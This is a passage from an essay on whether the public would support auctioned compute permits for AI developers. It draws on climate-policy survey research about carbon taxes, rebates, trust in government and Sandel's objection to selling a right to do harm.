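Support for a carbon tax changes by more than 20 points depending on how the government spends the revenue. If people think about AI as they do about climate, Christoph's plan to spend part of the auction revenue on auditors and safety work might be more popular than equal payments to everyone.

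The survey compared a rule with a price more closely by asking people in several EU countries about two ways to discourage combustion-engine cars: a ban, and a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. The ban was consistently more popular. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that people may think penalties are unfair because the rich can afford to pay them. Permits have the same weakness, since a rich developer can buy the right to use more compute, although its purchases can't raise the total allowed for all developers.

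Even so, the tradable global quota had far more support than the global tax. Under certain conditions, such as equal shares per person, the two would redistribute money in the same way. People may have thought a fixed quota would cut emissions more reliably. But the tax question also included how much their spending would rise, while the quota question mentioned no costs.

Fabre and colleagues surveyed another 8,000 people about a scheme that closely resembles an auctioned permit with a dividend. Companies would buy emission rights under a global cap, and the revenue would fund a small income for every adult in the world. Although respondents were told that the average person in their country would lose money, 76 percent supported the scheme in four European countries and 54 percent did in the United States.

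Respondents might have claimed to support the scheme just to seem generous. To check this, the researchers showed some people a list of policies that included the scheme and others the same list without it. Each person said only how many policies they supported, so nobody had to reveal an opinion about any single policy. The average number was 0.62 higher when the list included the scheme, which implies about 62 percent support. When asked directly, 65 percent had said they supported it, so there was little sign of exaggeration.

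Americans' support for the scheme fell by 11 points after they read six arguments against it and three in favour, and by 7 points when they only had to think of pros and cons themselves. A compute permit scheme would face a much longer campaign, in which the companies that had to buy permits could pay for advertisements against it.

The comparison with climate policy may understate support for compute permits in one respect. In the 20-country survey, the strongest predictor of people's views on climate policy was the belief that their own household would lose money, which explained about 15 percent of the variation. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol, whereas a cap on compute would cost most households little directly. They might pay more for AI services or find that the services improve more slowly.

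### Understanding a policy and trusting it

The 20-country survey also tested whether explanations help. Randomly chosen groups watched a video about the effects of climate change in their country, a five-minute video about how three policies work, both videos or neither. The policies were a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax with cash payments and a green infrastructure programme. The climate video made people more willing to donate money or sign a petition, but it barely changed their views on the policies. The policy video increased support for the policies. By analogy, a campaign for compute permits might do better to explain how the permits would reduce danger than to describe an AI catastrophe.

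Trust in government explained less than 2 percent of the variation in support in that survey, but this probably understates its importance. The calculation compares people who have the same beliefs about what a policy would do, and some people may believe the policy won't work because they distrust the government. In their study of global schemes, Fabre and colleagues found that trust in government was one of the strongest correlates of support.

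French opinion on a carbon tax shows that people can distrust a policy even after it is clearly explained to them. Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed about 3,000 people in early 2019, a few months after mass protests over fuel taxes began. They described a higher carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public by paying each adult €110 a year. About 70 percent rejected it and 10 percent approved. Respondents overestimated what they would lose, wrongly thought the policy would hurt the poor most, and doubted that it would help the environment.

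Douenne and Fabre then used each household's heating, driving and home size to estimate whether it would gain or lose, and told respondents the result. The estimate was right about five times out of six. People who opposed the tax tended to dismiss the estimate when it showed they would gain. They may have distrusted the researchers or the government, or rejected evidence that conflicted with their politics. Some may have had a good reason, because their estimate could be wrong and a later government could stop the payments.

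A citizen could understand that developers are allowed to use 90 units of compute this year and still doubt that the auditors have found all the compute they use. Explaining the cap better wouldn't remove that doubt. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government didn't predict whether people thought AI needed regulation, but the question was about regulation in general. Trust might matter more for a particular scheme run by a particular agency.

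### Whether people notice the payments

Supporters of carbon taxes have long hoped that returning the money to the public would win people over. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) tested whether it did in Canada and Switzerland, then the only countries with such rebates. Every Swiss resident gets the same amount, but it comes as a discount on health insurance, and residents are notified of it once a year. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

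Few people in Switzerland or Canada knew much about the rebates, and most underestimated them. When Mildenberger and colleagues told people the true amount, support rose only modestly in Switzerland and may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebates depended more on which party they supported than on how much money they received.

These rebates were easy to miss, so the study doesn't rule out that a more visible payment would work. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) suggested posting cheques, which the Canadian government was already planning to do. Canada began quarterly payments in July 2022, but it ended the consumer carbon charge in 2025 after years of Conservative campaigning against it. Rising food and housing prices may also have hurt the policy, so its end isn't conclusive evidence against visible payments.

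A dividend from compute permits might be too small to notice. The $900 million auction in the earlier example would come to about $2.65 for each person in the United States. Paying each person $100 a year would take about $34 billion. Plan A's far larger dividend would be noticeable, but it depends on AI-run factories making the economy enormously richer. People might also support that plan more for the money than for the limit on compute.

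### The objection to selling a right to do harm

Some people would object to permits even if they understood them and trusted the auditors. The philosopher Michael Sandel made the best-known version of this objection in a 1997 New York Times article, *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*. He argued that a fine marks pollution as wrong, whereas a fee makes it just another business expense. In his example, a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon has still done something wrong, even if he happily pays the fine. Sandel also thought that letting rich countries avoid cutting their own emissions by paying would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that a climate agreement needs.

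Several economists, including Eric Maskin, Steven Shavell and Robert Stavins, replied in letters to the newspaper. The economic case for trading is that a modern economy can't stop all pollution at once, so any workable rule allows some of it. A direct limit also gives companies a right to pollute, for free. Trading makes cuts cheaper, which should make a stricter cap easier to pass. Anyone who thinks the cap is too loose can buy permits and leave them unused, as environmental groups did in the sulphur dioxide market. That would be harder with compute, where a single permit might cost $10 million instead of a few hundred dollars.

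Sandel later softened his view of carbon trading. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he accepted that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing. The harm comes from emitting too much. Using compute isn't wrong in itself either, and most compute goes to harmless work.

His worry that a price can weaken a moral rule has some experimental support. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. A developer that had bought permits might similarly feel that it had paid for the risk and take fewer precautions. But under a cap, it couldn't use more compute than the permits allowed, whereas nothing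 limited how many parents could be late.

Suppose each $10 million permit added one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe that killed everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 800,000 deaths per permit, so the company would be paying $12.50 per death. At that level of risk, the regulator shouldn't allow the compute at all. The objection might seem much stronger in this case, but giving the permits away or banning their resale would be worse, because the company would impose the same risk and pay nothing.

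If each permit added only a one-in-100-billion risk, the expected toll would be 0.08 deaths, and the permit price would come to $125 million per expected death. That is far more than governments normally spend to save a life. So most of the outrage depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. The same objection applies equally to untradable limits and taxes set at the same level.

Catastrophic risk does strengthen two parts of the objection. A company can compensate people for a damaged lake, but nobody could pay compensation after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The risk would also fall on people in countries that had no say in the cap and received none of the auction revenue. Paying them beforehand could partly answer the complaint about revenue, but it wouldn't amount to consent. Direct limits have this problem too, but a public sale makes it more obvious, because a government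 would be taking money for a risk it imposes on foreigners.

### What a better survey could test

A survey about compute permits could test whether people understand the rule as well as whether they recognise the term. Researchers could give each person a one-sentence description of a cap, a tax or a ceiling on each run, chosen at random, and then ask what the rule allows. For example, they could ask people who read about the cap whether total compute rises when one company sells ten permits to another, and people who read about the tax whether the government knows the total in advance. Comparing the scores would show which rule people can state most accurately. Fabre and colleagues offered $50 gift cards for correct answers about who would gain and lose from their scheme, and rewarding correct answers would work here too.

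Another useful question would be whether the best AI model could become more capable if the cap stayed at 90 units for three years. The right answer is yes, because methods improve. Someone who answered the trading question correctly but got this one wrong would understand the rule but expect too much from it. If most people made that mistake, the scheme's simple public description would be misleading.

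Such a survey could measure whether people can state a rule, but not whether they would trust it after someone stole permits or a developer hid a data centre. People are poor at predicting how they would react to a scandal, and before the scheme begins, they have no record of how the regulator behaves. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a real failure. Those people might still understand the rule but no longer believe the published total.
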